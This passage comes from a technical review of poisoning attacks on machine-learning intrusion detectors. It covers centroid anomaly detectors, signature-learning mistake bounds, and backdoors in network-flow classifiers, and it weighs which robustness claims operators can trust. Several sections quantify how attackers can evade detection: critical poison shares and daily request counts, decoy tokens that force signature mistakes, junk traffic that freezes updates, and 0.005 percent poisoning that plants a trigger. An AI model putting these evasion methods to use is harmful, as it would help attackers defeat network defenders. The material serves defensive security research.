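At ν = 0.05 and α = 0.005, the ceiling rises from 0.053 to 0.058. With a threshold of 5 percent it would be 0.108, about twice the original. The proof also assumes that honest traffic is symmetric along the direction of the attack. Otherwise, resetting the centre could move it towards the exploit. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that this assumption can fail for some kernels.

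The safeguard keeps honest traffic influencing the centre, but it may not raise an alarm if the attacker's target exploit is nearby. Suppose an honest request lies 0.98 radii from the centre, at a right angle to the direction of the attack. After the centre has moved 0.18 radii, the request is √(0.98² + 0.18²), or about 0.996, radii away, so the detector still accepts it. If most honest requests lie in such directions, the attack can succeed with very few extra false alarms.

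To choose a threshold, Kloft and Laskov set the radius for a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and ran attacks of up to 10,000 steps with different values of ν. For each value, they recorded the highest false positive rate in ten runs, and they concluded that 0.5 percent was a reasonable limit. A threshold that is too low would keep updates off most of the time, and one that is too high would let an attack pass unnoticed. The basis for their choice is coarse, because they measured the rate on 500 held-out requests, where a threshold of 0.5 percent separates two rejected requests from three.

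An operator could measure the rate more precisely by storing new data for a period such as 24 hours before training on it, as Kloft and Laskov suggest. At their site, a day's traffic would contain about 15 false alarms at the normal rate and 73 at the threshold. Someone would still have to decide which rejected requests were harmless. If the operator counted every rejection instead, an outsider could stop the updates by sending a few dozen strange requests. An abrupt but legitimate change in traffic would also stop the updates, when the detector most needs to adapt.

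### Tests on recorded web traffic

Kloft and Laskov drew their 2,950 honest requests at random from ten days of recorded traffic, which contained 145,069 requests with an average length of 489 bytes. The 69 attack instances came from 20 real exploits, which they launched in a virtual network. They edited details such as web addresses to match the honest requests, so that the detector could not recognise an attack by an irrelevant difference.

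They first checked that the detector worked without poisoning. They trained it on 1,000 honest requests and tested it on 500 others mixed with ten attacks, whose exploits differed from those used to choose its settings. Over 1,000 repetitions, it scored 0.987 on a measure of detection at false positive rates below 1 percent, where 1 is perfect. A more complicated kernel raised the score only to 0.989, so they used the simpler one in the remaining experiments.

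Kloft and Laskov tested an attacker with full control of the traffic against the detector that discards the nearest stored point, because the other rules are easier to attack. They trained the detector on 250 honest requests and, for one instance of each exploit, counted the attack points needed before the detector accepted the exploit. Replacing between 2 and 35 percent of the original number of training points was enough, or about 5 to 88 requests. The centre moved at roughly half the speed that the average-out formula gives, which Kloft and Laskov attribute to the approximations used to turn ideal attack points into real requests.

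They then calculated critical shares for a detector trained on 1,000 requests. For each exploit, they took the median distance of its instances from the edge of the ball and averaged the results over ten training sets:

| Exploit | Displacement needed (D) | Critical share |
|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| AWStats ConfigDir | 0.067 | 6.3% |
| Barracuda Image | 0.073 | 6.8% |
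| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% |
| Pajax Execute | 0.107 | 9.7% |
| The other 15 exploits | 0.153 to 0.179 | 13.2% to 15.2% |

The text of the 2012 paper gives a range of 5 to 20 percent, but none of the 20 values in the table is above 15.2 percent. The conference version gives 5 to 15 percent, which fits the table. Kloft and Laskov think that generating such a share of the traffic on a busy site could be very expensive.

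An attacker who can use any of these exploits will choose the easiest, so the relevant measure of the detector's protection is the 5.5 percent at the top of the table, not the average of 12.6 percent. The real figure may be even lower because the distances are medians, and some instances of an exploit may lie closer to the ball than its entry indicates. An attacker could also lower the figure by rewriting an exploit to resemble honest traffic before starting to poison the detector.

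These percentages describe one web server, one kind of detector and exploits from a single toolkit. Honest requests at another site may vary more, which would require a larger ball and could leave the same exploits closer to its edge or inside it. The critical shares also assume an attack that pushes the mean in a straight line, so they don't apply to detectors that use something other than a mean. To find the critical share for a different system, an operator has to measure the distances again on that system's traffic.

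Kloft and Laskov first tested the theory by simulating the model on artificial data, with honest points spread uniformly over a circle, ν = 5 percent and n = 100,000. The displacement, averaged over ten runs, closely followed the formula over 500,000 arrivals. They then attacked the average-out detector on the web traffic, using the farthest and the nearest exploit in the table. The farthest, which targets Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server, has a predicted critical share of 15.2 percent. The attack failed at 5, 10 and 14 percent and succeeded at 16 percent. For the nearest exploit, the predicted critical share is 5.5 percent, and the attack failed at 4.5 percent and succeeded at 6 percent. The paper's text gives the failed share as 0.45, but the plot shows this is a misprint for 0.045.

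Kloft and Laskov call the bounds surprisingly tight. They compare the result for the IIS exploit with a prediction for false positive rates up to 0.5 percent, but they calculated the critical shares in their table with the simpler formula, in which α is zero. Including α = 0.005 lowers the predicted shares to 14.8 and 5.0 percent. The simulation results match these values too, so the results cannot show which formula is more accurate.

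Conditions in the simulations also favoured the theory. In the experiment on false alarms, Kloft and Laskov drew the honest requests repeatedly from a fixed set of 500, so the honest mean could not drift as it would on a live server. Mixing requests from all ten days also removed any daily pattern. The attacks for the two exploits lasted ten windows each. If those windows held 1,000 requests, like the training sets, the attacker with 14 percent was less than two standard deviations short of the target, and a longer run might have succeeded.

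## Counting the mistakes an attacker can force on a signature learner

The critical shares measured on the Fraunhofer traffic hold only for a detector built around a mean. Many intrusion-detection systems look for specific byte patterns instead, and researchers have proved bounds that, under certain assumptions, apply to every algorithm that learns such patterns. These bounds are on the number of mistakes the learner makes, and they involve no noise rate because the attacker can cause the mistakes without falsifying any labels.

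### Learning from one example at a time

The PAC guarantee assumes that training and test data come from one distribution. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, drops both that assumption and the separate training period. Examples arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts each label, sees the correct one, and may change its rule before the next example. A *mistake bound* limits the number of wrong predictions over any sequence of examples that some rule in the class fits. An adversary may choose the examples and their order. The bound does not indicate when the mistakes will happen, because the adversary can repeat a familiar example a million times before presenting a new one.

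The *halving algorithm* keeps a list of the rules that agree with every label so far, and predicts whatever most of them predict. When the prediction is wrong, at least half of the listed rules were wrong too, and the algorithm deletes them. A list of 1,024 rules shrinks to at most 512 after one mistake, 256 after two, and one after ten. The true rule always stays on the list, so the algorithm cannot make an eleventh mistake. In general, it makes at most log₂|C| mistakes on a class of |C| rules.

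For some classes, no deterministic learner can improve on the log₂|C| bound. Suppose a request is harmful if its length exceeds a cut-off, and there are 1,024 possible cut-offs. The adversary presents a length that half of the cut-offs would make harmful. Whatever the learner predicts, the adversary says it is wrong. This leaves 512 possible cut-offs, so the adversary can repeat the step nine more times and force ten mistakes in all. If the cut-off can be any real number, the adversary can force mistakes indefinitely, although the VC dimension is only 1 and a PAC learner needs few examples. For other classes, log₂|C| is far too high. If each of 1,024 rules accepts a different single input, the halving algorithm makes at most one mistake, because that mistake reveals the true rule.

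The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the exact number of mistakes an adversary can force. It is the largest number of rounds for which the adversary can plan its questions so that either answer to each one leaves some rule in the class consistent with all the answers so far. Littlestone's *standard optimal algorithm* never makes more mistakes than this, and no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) notes that this exact match holds only for deterministic learners with correct labels. A randomised learner can do better, but *Private Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) puts the lowest expected number of mistakes it can guarantee between half the Littlestone dimension and all of it.

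### Planting decoys in a worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. A *signature* is a test for the worm's traffic. It is often a conjunction, meaning a list of byte patterns, or *tokens*, that must all be present. A worm's author can vary most of the code from copy to copy, but some tokens, such as a return address, usually have to stay for the exploit to work. *Polygraph*, by Newsome, Karp and Song, relied on this to generate signatures of several separate tokens automatically. *On the Convergence Rates of Learning-based Signature Generation Schemes* (Valizadeh and van Dijk, 2019) reports that a later system, Hamsa, needed only 100 to 500 samples of an unknown worm to reduce the share it missed to 5 percent.

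However, the attacker writes those samples. Suppose an exploit needs the tokens "aaaa" and "bbbb", and the attacker adds two useless tokens, "cccc" and "dddd", to every copy. If the learner produces a signature that requires all four, the attacker can leave "cccc" out of the next copy to evade it. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) used tricks of this kind to attack Polygraph with correctly labelled samples.

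*Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) generalised these attacks. It defines the *reflecting set* of a needed token as all the tokens, including the needed one, that the learner treats as equally likely to be in the true signature. In the example, the reflecting sets are {aaaa, cccc} and {bbbb, dddd}, which gives four possible signatures. If the exploit needs k tokens and each reflecting set contains s tokens, there are s^k possible signatures.

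The size of the sets depends on both the learner and the attacker. A learner that checks only whether single tokens are rare in normal traffic might be unable to choose among four tokens in each set, while one that also checks pairs of tokens might narrow each set to two. Venkataraman and colleagues expect attackers to find decoys for most learners that rely on traffic statistics, because so many byte patterns are rare. They assume that the attacker knows which features and algorithm the learner uses, though perhaps not its exact settings. The learner may use any function as its rule, and it receives the correct label after every prediction, for example from software that monitors the targeted computer.

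### How many mistakes the attacker can force

Under these assumptions, the attacker can use binary search to force any deterministic learner to make at least k log₂ s mistakes. The attacker sends a string that contains half of the tokens from one reflecting set and every token from the others. The string is malicious exactly when the needed token is in the chosen half. Whatever the learner predicts, some possible signature would make the prediction wrong, and half of the set remains in doubt. By repeating this on the remaining half, the attacker can cause log₂ s mistakes for each of the k sets.

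If the signature has two tokens, each with a reflecting set of two, the attacker might first send a string containing "aaaa", "bbbb" and "dddd". If the learner predicts "malicious", it is wrong when the exploit needs "cccc". If it predicts "harmless", it is wrong when the exploit needs "aaaa". A similar string for the other set causes a second mistake.

The halving algorithm makes at most log₂(s^k) = k log₂ s mistakes, so the bound is exact, but the algorithm has to keep track of s^k signatures. Winnow, a fast algorithm that Littlestone introduced in the 1988 paper, multiplies the weights of tokens up or down after each mistake and makes on the order of k(log s + log k) mistakes. The Perceptron, another fast algorithm, adds to its weights instead of multiplying them. *The Perceptron algorithm versus Winnow* (Kivinen, Warmuth and Auer, 1997) gives an adversary strategy that forces the Perceptron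 to make a number of mistakes proportional to kN, where N is the total number of tokens. For k = 10 and N = 10,000, that is about 100,000 mistakes, compared with roughly 130 for Winnow, ignoring constants. The proof is for rules of the form "A or B or C", but a conjunction also has that form if it is written as "harmless if A, B or C is missing".

For randomised learners, Venkataraman and colleagues prove a lower bound of half as many mistakes, ½k log₂ s, in expectation. The same argument answers the objection that the binary search is impractical because a real attacker cannot change which tokens the exploit needs after seeing the learner's predictions. If every token in a reflecting set is equally likely to be the needed one, each string in the search has an even chance of being malicious, so any learner, deterministic or not, misclassifies half of the strings on average.

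The attacker can force more mistakes if the operator allows only one kind of error. A learner that must never raise a false alarm has to require every token that might be needed. The attacker leaves out one decoy at a time, and each new copy gets past the signature while revealing only that one token was unnecessary, so the learner can miss k(s − 1) copies. A learner that must never miss a worm has to flag every string that any possible signature would match. The attacker sends harmless strings that each contain one token from every set, and each false alarm rules out just one signature, so the attacker can cause s^k − 1 false alarms.

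The table gives these lower bounds for the two-token example, for a signature of ten tokens with the same small reflecting sets, and for ten tokens with larger sets:

| Learner | k = 2, s = 2 | k = 10, s = 2 | k = 10, s = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| Randomised, expected mistakes | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| No false alarms allowed | 2 missed worms | 10 missed worms | 150 missed worms |
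| No missed worms allowed | 3 false alarms | 1,023 false alarms | 1.1 trillion false alarms |

Venkataraman and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to the information in each kind of example. A malicious string contains all the needed tokens, so any token absent from it can be ruled out. A harmless string lacks at least one needed token but does not show which. Allowing a learner a few errors of the kind it was forbidden to make can therefore greatly reduce the bound on the other kind. With ten tokens and sets of two, allowing one missed worm reduces the lower bound on false alarms from 1,023 to 31, while allowing one false alarm reduces the lower bound on missed worms only from ten to nine.

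The model lets the learner update after every string, but a real system takes time to produce and distribute a new signature. Until then, the attacker can send the same string to as many computers as the network allows. Even ten mistakes may therefore be harmful, because each may represent many infections.

Valizadeh and van Dijk modelled how the speed of learning affects a worm's spread. In their model, the chance that a malicious packet gets past the filter after the defender has collected l samples is (A/(A + l))^a, where A measures how slowly learning starts and a measures how strongly it accelerates. They assumed 350,000 vulnerable computers on the internet, A = 1,000, and a defender that captures one malicious packet in a thousand. With a = 2, at most 83 computers become infected, but for a ≤ 1 the model gives no upper limit. The maximum number of new infections is proportional to A,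 so decoys that made A ten times larger would raise the limit for a = 2 to about 816. This figure is an inference, because Valizadeh and van Dijk did not model deceptive attackers. In 2019 they wrote that such attacks were possible in theory but that nobody had yet observed them in the wild.

### Exploits that stand out from normal traffic

Many of the strings in these proofs would never occur in normal traffic. An operator loses little if the detector blocks a harmless string that only the attacker would send. Venkataraman and colleagues therefore also considered a learner that only has to correctly classify malicious strings and harmless strings that occur regularly.

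The bound then depends on the *overlap ratio* q, the fraction of the signature's tokens that appear together in normal traffic. If a signature has ten tokens and at most five of them appear together in normal traffic, q is 0.5. For learners whose rule is a linear classifier, the attacker can force at least

$$\log_{1/q} s$$

mistakes if the learner is deterministic, and a quarter of that in expectation if it is randomised. At q = 0.5 and s = 16, the deterministic bound is 4 mistakes instead of 40. At q = 0.9, where normal traffic contains nine of the ten tokens together, it rises to about 26.

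A low lower bound removes one reason to expect a learner to fail, but it does not prove that the learner will do well. Venkataraman and colleagues say only that pattern extraction *may* work for such exploits if few or none of the labels are false. The weaker bound also applies only to linear classifiers, whereas the general bounds apply to any form of rule the learner uses.

### What a bound on every algorithm adds

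A successful attack on Polygraph exposes a weakness that a better algorithm might not share. Hamsa, for example, was presented as more resistant to attack. The lower bounds, however, apply to every algorithm, existing or future, that faces reflecting sets of a given size. A developer can still reduce the number of mistakes to the bound, or make the reflecting sets smaller, but a cleverer deterministic algorithm using the same evidence cannot get below k log₂ s mistakes.

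More expressive signatures do not avoid the bound either. A learner that can output regular expressions must still handle exploits whose true signature is a conjunction, and the binary search works against it just as well. A signature based on different evidence might avoid the bound. In *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, Brumley, Newsome and colleagues analyse the flaw in the program that the exploit attacks, and aim for a signature that matches every exploit of that flaw. Useless tokens in the worm do not change the flaw. If the attacker cannot create any convincing decoys, each reflecting set contains only the needed token, so s = 1 and the bound is zero. Applying the theorem to a particular system therefore requires an estimate of how many convincing decoys an attacker could create, which the theorem does not provide.

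The bounds also assume a fixed exploit. Every mistake rules out some signatures, so a good learner eventually finds the right one. An attacker who switches to an exploit with different tokens can force a new series of mistakes.

### When some of the labels are false

The halving algorithm can fail after a single false label, because it may permanently delete the true rule. The *closure algorithm* has a similar problem. Like the interval learner, it predicts "positive" only for inputs inside the smallest rule that contains all the positive examples so far. For signatures, it starts by requiring every token and drops any token missing from a string labeled malicious. With correct labels, it never raises a false alarm and misses at most k(s − 1) worms, which is the lowest possible number. But if a harmless string without "aaaa" is labeled "malicious", the algorithm stops requiring "aaaa" and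 can raise false alarms forever.

Auer and Cesa-Bianchi (1994), in *On-Line Learning with Malicious Noise and the Closure Algorithm*, extended the closure algorithm to tolerate false labels. The adversary in the mistake-bound model already chooses every input, so false labels are the only further corruption available to it. Their result applies to *intersection-closed* classes, in which the overlap of two rules is also a rule, as with intervals and conjunctions. If the original algorithm makes at most m mistakes with correct labels and K labels are false, the extended version makes at most

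$$m + (b+1)K$$

mistakes, where b is a measure of the class's complexity. For m = 10 and b = 4, three false labels raise the limit from 10 to 25.

Any deterministic learner can be marked wrong at least twice for each false label, even if the class has only two rules. The adversary keeps presenting an input on which the rules disagree and always says that the prediction was wrong. After 2K + 1 rounds, the learner has been marked wrong every time, but one of the two rules contradicts at most K of the labels and so could be the true rule.

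If the attacker corrupts a fixed share of the rounds, the mistakes never stop. In the same example, with 1 percent false labels over 10,000 rounds, K is 100 and the limit is 510 mistakes, or 5.1 percent of predictions. Over longer sequences, that percentage approaches (b + 1)η, which is 5 percent.

Auer and Cesa-Bianchi also showed how to turn any algorithm for this noisy online model into a PAC learner that tolerates malicious noise, while preserving its efficiency. For several classes, their extended algorithm is fast and tolerates the highest noise rate that any learner can. Auer's *Learning nested differences in the presence of malicious noise* (1997) covers rules with exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions, such as "100 to 900 bytes, but not 300 to 400". Its PAC algorithm tolerates a noise rate that depends on the VC dimension of the simple rules being combined, however complex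 the combination. The 2023 paper on the randomised Littlestone dimension characterised the best possible mistake bounds for deterministic and randomised learners when the best rule in the class contradicts a limited number of labels.

False labels can also come from the learner itself, as when a signature system trains on traffic that an earlier version classified. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (2025) studies an adversary that can replay the learner's past predictions as if they were true labels. A mistake counts only when the adversary reveals the true label. Replayed errors easily mislead both the halving algorithm and Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm, but a learner based on closure makes the fewest mistakes possible in this setting. That minimum is the *extended threshold dimension*, which can be arbitrarily large even for classes whose Littlestone dimension stays constant.

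## Judging whether a bound protects a deployed detector

A claim that a detector "tolerates 5 percent poisoning" is hard to use unless the operator knows what the 5 percent is a share of, what period it covers, and which attacker it assumes. The operator can check such a claim by comparing each assumption of the theorem or experiment behind it with the running system. Kloft and Laskov calculated critical shares of 5.5 to 15.2 percent for their web traffic, depending on the exploit. These figures are a convenient example because their theorem states its assumptions explicitly.

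### Clean data at the start

The theorem assumes that only harmless points went into the first centre. A bad point can do more damage then than later, because no ball exists yet to exclude it. In a mean of 1,000 points, one point 180 radii away moves the centre by 0.18 radii, which is enough to make the detector accept the farthest exploit in the Fraunhofer tests. Kloft and Laskov's detector scales every request to the same length, so no point can lie that far out, but not every detector does this.

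Logs from working systems may already contain an attack. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) tested provenance-based detectors, which examine records of how programs, files and network connections affected one another, on intrusions in industrial settings. In a case of information theft, the four days of training logs contained both normal and malicious activity. One detector, NodLink, still raised alarms. Training on sandbox logs instead led to more of the malicious activity being caught, but also to more false alarms, because the sandbox data differed so much from the test data. An operator who cannot vouch for the original logs therefore can't simply substitute clean ones from elsewhere. For a detector that starts from 1,000 requests, checking them by hand may be the better option.

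### A fixed radius and steady traffic

Kloft and Laskov's theorem assumes a fixed radius. Suppose an operator instead refits both the centre and the radius every night on all of the day's requests, choosing the radius that leaves out 0.1 percent of them. In a batch of 1,000, that excludes one request, so the ball reaches the second most distant. An attacker who sends two requests far from everything else can therefore stretch the ball to the nearer of them. This takes only 0.2 percent of the batch, however high the critical share would be with a fixed radius. The same problem affects any alarm threshold set as a percentile of unchecked data.

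The theorem also assumes that honest traffic keeps the same mean. An operator can test this by measuring how far the honest mean moved in past traffic that someone has checked, and can then subtract that distance from the displacement each exploit needs. A drift of 0.05 radii towards the nearest Fraunhofer exploit would leave 0.008 radii for the attacker to add, so the critical share would fall from 5.5 to 0.8 percent. The same drift towards the farthest exploit would lower its critical share from 15.2 to 11.4 percent.

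Drift can also hide an attack. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) describes a detector for indoor farms that retrains on a rolling window, because plant growth and seasonal heating and ventilation change the normal readings. An attacker can disguise small anomalies that grow over several weeks as part of this change, until the detector treats a harmful rise in humidity as normal. The paper presents this as a threat to plan for and does not measure it. Published detection scores may not help much in judging this risk, because many researchers leave drift out. According to *METANOIA* (2025), most anomaly detectors based on provenance records seem not to address drift.

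### What the percentage is a share of

The critical share is a fraction of the points that reach training. Suppose a server receives 100,000 harmless requests a day, but its training pipeline drops 90,000 of them as duplicates. An attacker then needs only about 580 distinct requests, less than 0.6 percent of the traffic, to make up 5.5 percent of the training data.

Published experiments calculate the poisoning rate as a share of different totals. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) measure the poison relative to the clean data, so adding 10 percent gives a training set that is 9.09 percent poison. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports results with 15 percent of the attack labels false, or 170 out of 1,134. If those labels belong to the 1,600 examples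 used to train the classifier, the false ones make up about 10.6 percent of the training data.

Some experiments assume that attackers supply an extreme share of the new training data, to isolate the effect of poisoning. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), the attacker supplies every new sample that the defender adds when retraining. Attackers can get samples into the training data because the defender collects files from platforms where anyone can upload them. But a defender who receives 2 percent of new samples from attackers cannot use this experiment to predict the damage.

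The period over which the noise rate is measured matters as much as the denominator. Kearns and Li did not expect anyone to know the exact rate in practice and thought it would probably vary over time, so they gave their learner an upper limit on the rate instead. For a detector that keeps retraining, that limit has to cover the highest hourly rate, not just the daily average.

### The cost of reaching a critical share

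If a site receives L harmless requests a day, an attacker who wants a share ν of the total must send

$$\frac{L\nu}{1-\nu}$$

requests a day. At the critical share, ν/(1 − ν) equals the displacement D that the exploit needs, so the number is simply L × D. For the nearest and farthest Fraunhofer exploits, this gives:

| Harmless requests a day | Attack requests a day for a 5.5% share | Attack requests a day for a 15.2% share |
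|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58 | 179 |
| 14,500 (the Fraunhofer server) | 840 | 2,600 |
| 100,000 | 5,800 | 17,900 |
| 100 million | 5.8 million | 17.9 million |

On the quietest of these sites, an attacker can reach the lower share with one request every 25 minutes. Kloft and Laskov expected the cost to be "exorbitantly high" on highly visible sites. That is plausible for the last row, where the attacker must send between 67 and 207 requests every second. But at 100,000 harmless requests a day, the higher share takes only one attack request every five seconds, which is less than 9 megabytes a day if attack requests are as long as the average Fraunhofer request, 489 bytes.

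Real attack requests would probably be longer. Kloft and Laskov's method builds them by joining pieces of genuine requests until the mixture of byte sequences is close to the ideal attack point. The attacker can hide this material in a part of the request that the server ignores. Kloft and Laskov note that large requests are conspicuous and may exhaust the attacker's resources, but making every request a hundred times longer would still require less than a gigabyte a day. At a site of this size, the attacker's main difficulty is more likely to be a limit on requests from a single address, or an administrator who notices the requests.

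The daily figures also assume that the attack has to last all day, but the time it needs depends on the window n. With n = 1,000 and a 16 percent share, the farthest exploit becomes acceptable after about 3,450 arrivals, of which 550 come from the attacker. A site with 1,000 harmless requests a day takes nearly three days to receive that many, while one with 100,000 takes about 42 minutes. The attacker sends the same number of requests in both cases. Heavy traffic raises that number only if the operator also enlarges the window. If the busier site used n = 100,000, the attack would again last nearly three days and take about 55,000 requests.

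### Freezing the updates instead of poisoning them

An attacker might deliberately trigger Kloft and Laskov's safeguard, which stops updates when the false positive rate passes 0.5 percent. This is an inference, since their theorem covers only attacks that try to get an exploit accepted. They mention "red herring" attacks, which use junk data to cause false alarms, but do not analyze them.

If the operator counts every rejected request as a false alarm, an attacker needs far fewer requests to freeze the detector than to poison it. On a site with 100,000 harmless requests a day and a normal false positive rate of 0.1 percent, roughly 400 junk requests would push the measured rate above the threshold, whereas the nearest exploit takes 5,800 requests a day. On a site with 1,000 harmless requests a day, five junk requests would be enough.

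Counting only requests that someone has confirmed as harmless defeats this attack, but the attacker can also cause real false alarms by moving the centre. Suppose 0.6 percent of honest requests form a cluster 0.97 radii from the centre. Moving the centre slightly more than 0.03 radii directly away from the cluster would put the whole cluster outside the ball. The critical share for that displacement is about 2.9 percent, or 3,000 requests a day against 100,000, which is about half of what the nearest exploit needs. The attacker doesn't need an exploit in that direction, because the aim is only to stop the updates.

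A frozen detector cannot adapt to changes in honest traffic, so false alarms may keep rising after the attacker has stopped. An operator who uses the safeguard needs a plan for restarting updates, such as starting from a batch of recent requests that someone has checked.

Other detectors can be poisoned without any rise in false alarms. In the experiment with 170 false labels, the quantum classifier classified more traffic as harmless, including real attacks. False alarms fell as a result, so a safeguard like Kloft and Laskov's would not have detected the poisoning.

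### Deleting honest data

In the centroid theorem the attacker can add points but never remove them. Someone who can delete records may be able to move the centre without sending a single request. If a tenth of the honest points lie on average half a radius behind the centre, as seen from the exploit, removing them moves the mean forward by

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.056$$

radii. The nearest Fraunhofer exploit needs 0.058.

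An operator should check for this permission along the whole path from the server to the training set, including log collectors and backup systems. *NLLog* (2026) presents a detector that rewrites system logs as ordinary language. Its threat model excludes attackers who can change log contents, insert fabricated entries or suppress logging. An intruder who controls the machine that writes the logs might be able to do all three, so such a detector needs separate protection for its logs.

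### Average error and the exploit that matters

A bound on average error may hold even if the detector misses the specific attack it was installed to catch. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on a public dataset of network flows, each described by over 80 features such as duration and the time between packets. They altered a tiny fraction of the training data to plant a backdoor, so that the network would misclassify attacks with a particular trigger in one or two features.

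For brute-force attacks, the backdoor worked 28 percent of the time with 0.001 percent of the training data poisoned, 79 percent of the time with 0.002 percent, and every time with 0.005 percent. In a training set of a million flows, 0.005 percent is 50 flows. Triggers based on timing tended to need less poison than those based on packet rates. When Spelter and colleagues poisoned two features together, accuracy on ordinary data stayed at about 97 percent.

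In 2006, Barreno and colleagues proposed checking a retrained detector by testing it on known intrusions, variants of them and random points nearby. A network with such a backdoor would also pass this check unless the test set happened to include the trigger.

Spelter and colleagues search for the trigger instead. They change one feature at a time and rank the features by how large a change is needed to make the network misclassify attacks. Clean networks are also very sensitive to some features, and in one case the poisoned feature ranked 21st. The researchers therefore train a second network to imitate the first on a small set of trusted data, run the same search on both, and rank the features by the difference between the results. The poisoned feature usually came first in this new ranking, although in one test it came second.

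Removing the parts of the network that responded most to the trigger, then training the network further on clean data, cut the backdoor's success rate to between 1 and 3 percent for most poisoning levels. But at 0.005 percent poison, the backdoor still worked 26 percent of the time. The experiments cover one dataset and one type of network, and they do not certify that a network is clean when no trigger has been detected.

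The centroid detector's critical shares apply to chosen exploits, but for exploits nobody has seen yet, the operator has to guess how close to the ball they might lie.

### What poisoning experiments have measured

A tolerance measured in an experiment may be too high, because another attack might do more damage. Several recent studies did not use an optimised attack. *ContraLog* (2026), for example, relabelled randomly chosen abnormal log sequences as normal before training. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of abnormal sequences it catches with the share of its alarms that are real, declined moderately with up to 2 percent contamination and more sharply from 3 percent.

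Ozbek and colleagues tested eleven detectors on sensor data from a water-treatment testbed, and in their main comparison they added randomly chosen attack records to the normal training data. The results varied widely between detectors, so a tolerance measured for one says little about another:

| Study | Detector | Poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelter and colleagues | Neural network for network flows | 0.005% of training data | Backdoor works on all brute-force attacks |
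| Ozbek and colleagues | Nearest-neighbour detector | 1% of clean data | F1 falls from 0.85 to 0.34 |
| Ozbek and colleagues | Neural network for sequences (LSTM autoencoder) | 1% of clean data | F1 falls from 0.88 to 0.44 |
| Ozbek and colleagues | Principal component analysis | Up to 10% of clean data | F1 falls by at most 0.045 from 0.81 |
| *ContraLog* | Neural network for system logs | 5% contamination | F1 falls to 0.62 |
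| *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* | Quantum classifier | 10% of attack labels | No attacks missed |
| *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* | Quantum classifier | 15% of attack labels | 38.7% of attacks missed |

The nearest-neighbour detector judges a record by its distance to the fifth-closest training record, so a few attack records in the training data can make similar attacks look normal. The experiment may exaggerate this weakness because Ozbek and colleagues divided the records at random, which can put neighbouring moments of the same attack into both the poison and the test set. They also chose each detector's alarm threshold using clean, labelled data, which makes all the detectors look better than they would in a system where the poison had reached that data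 too.

The most stable detector in the tests, an isolation forest, lost no measurable F1 under any of the poisoning attacks. But it missed 42 percent of attacks even when trained on clean data, so stability alone is a poor reason to choose it.

Testing a detector with random contamination is clearly no substitute for testing it against an attack aimed at it. Principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which normal data vary and flags records that depart from them, looks safe in the table. Nelson found that such a detector on a computer network performed much worse when attackers designed their traffic to distort it. In one attack, junk traffic grew by a fixed percentage every week. At 5 or 15 percent, the detector missed many more attacks within a few weeks. The two detectors monitored different kinds of data, so the results aren't directly comparable.

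Nelson's thesis also tested Antidote, a more robust version of the network detector, which performed about as well as the original on clean data and was only slightly affected by the poisoning. Other remedies clean the training data or limit what the detector relearns. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) recommends cleaning the data before training and warns that generating extra training examples can spread existing contamination. *NLLog* proposes freezing its word statistics after a clean initial period. This reduces poisoning during retraining, but padding a malicious session with normal-looking entries remains the more serious threat.

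A method for cleaning the training data needs the same scrutiny as the detector. One such method trains many small models on different parts of the data and discards any point that some of them flag as anomalous. Kloft and Laskov object that an attacker who knows those models can craft points that none of them flags.

### Whether the theory is of practical use

Kloft and Laskov complained that PAC results on corrupted data were "not connected to modern learning algorithms". They wanted proofs about specific attacks on specific learners, obtained in four steps: describe the learner and attacker precisely, list the attacker's constraints, find the best attack, and bound what it can gain. Their complaint is right for someone running a centroid detector, because their method gives the number of requests needed to get a particular exploit accepted and no PAC theorem does. Its weakness is that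 the operator has to repeat the analysis for every new detector and attacker's goal. For example, their own theorem does not cover an attacker who wants to stop the detector from updating.

Kearns and Li take the more hopeful view that learning can compensate for errors of any kind if the error rate stays small. This holds for the average error of learners designed to tolerate noise. It does not hold for every learner, as the nearest-neighbour detector shows, or for each individual input, as the backdoors show. The error rate is also hard to keep small on a public server, where the operator doesn't control how many requests an attacker sends.

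The general limits are still useful for testing claims. Suppose a vendor promises an error below 1 percent with 5 percent malicious noise, whatever the traffic looks like. No learner with a deterministic hypothesis can guarantee an error below 5.3 percent under those conditions, and randomisation only lowers this to 2.6 percent. The promise must therefore depend on an assumption about the traffic or the attacker, which the operator can ask the vendor to state. An operator using Kloft and Laskov's approach could not rule out a claim about an unfamiliar algorithm so quickly.

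Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning could be secure, and described their own defences as speculative. They rightly treated this as a question about the whole system, including the administrator who might switch the detector off. They also identified a trade-off that better proofs have not removed: relying more on prior knowledge makes a learner harder for an attacker to influence, but also less able to adapt to honest data. They wrote that as an attacker's control over the data grows, the best strategy is to ignore data that might be tainted. On a site where 58 requests a day are enough to reach a critical share, that means retraining only on requests that someone has checked, or not retraining at all.
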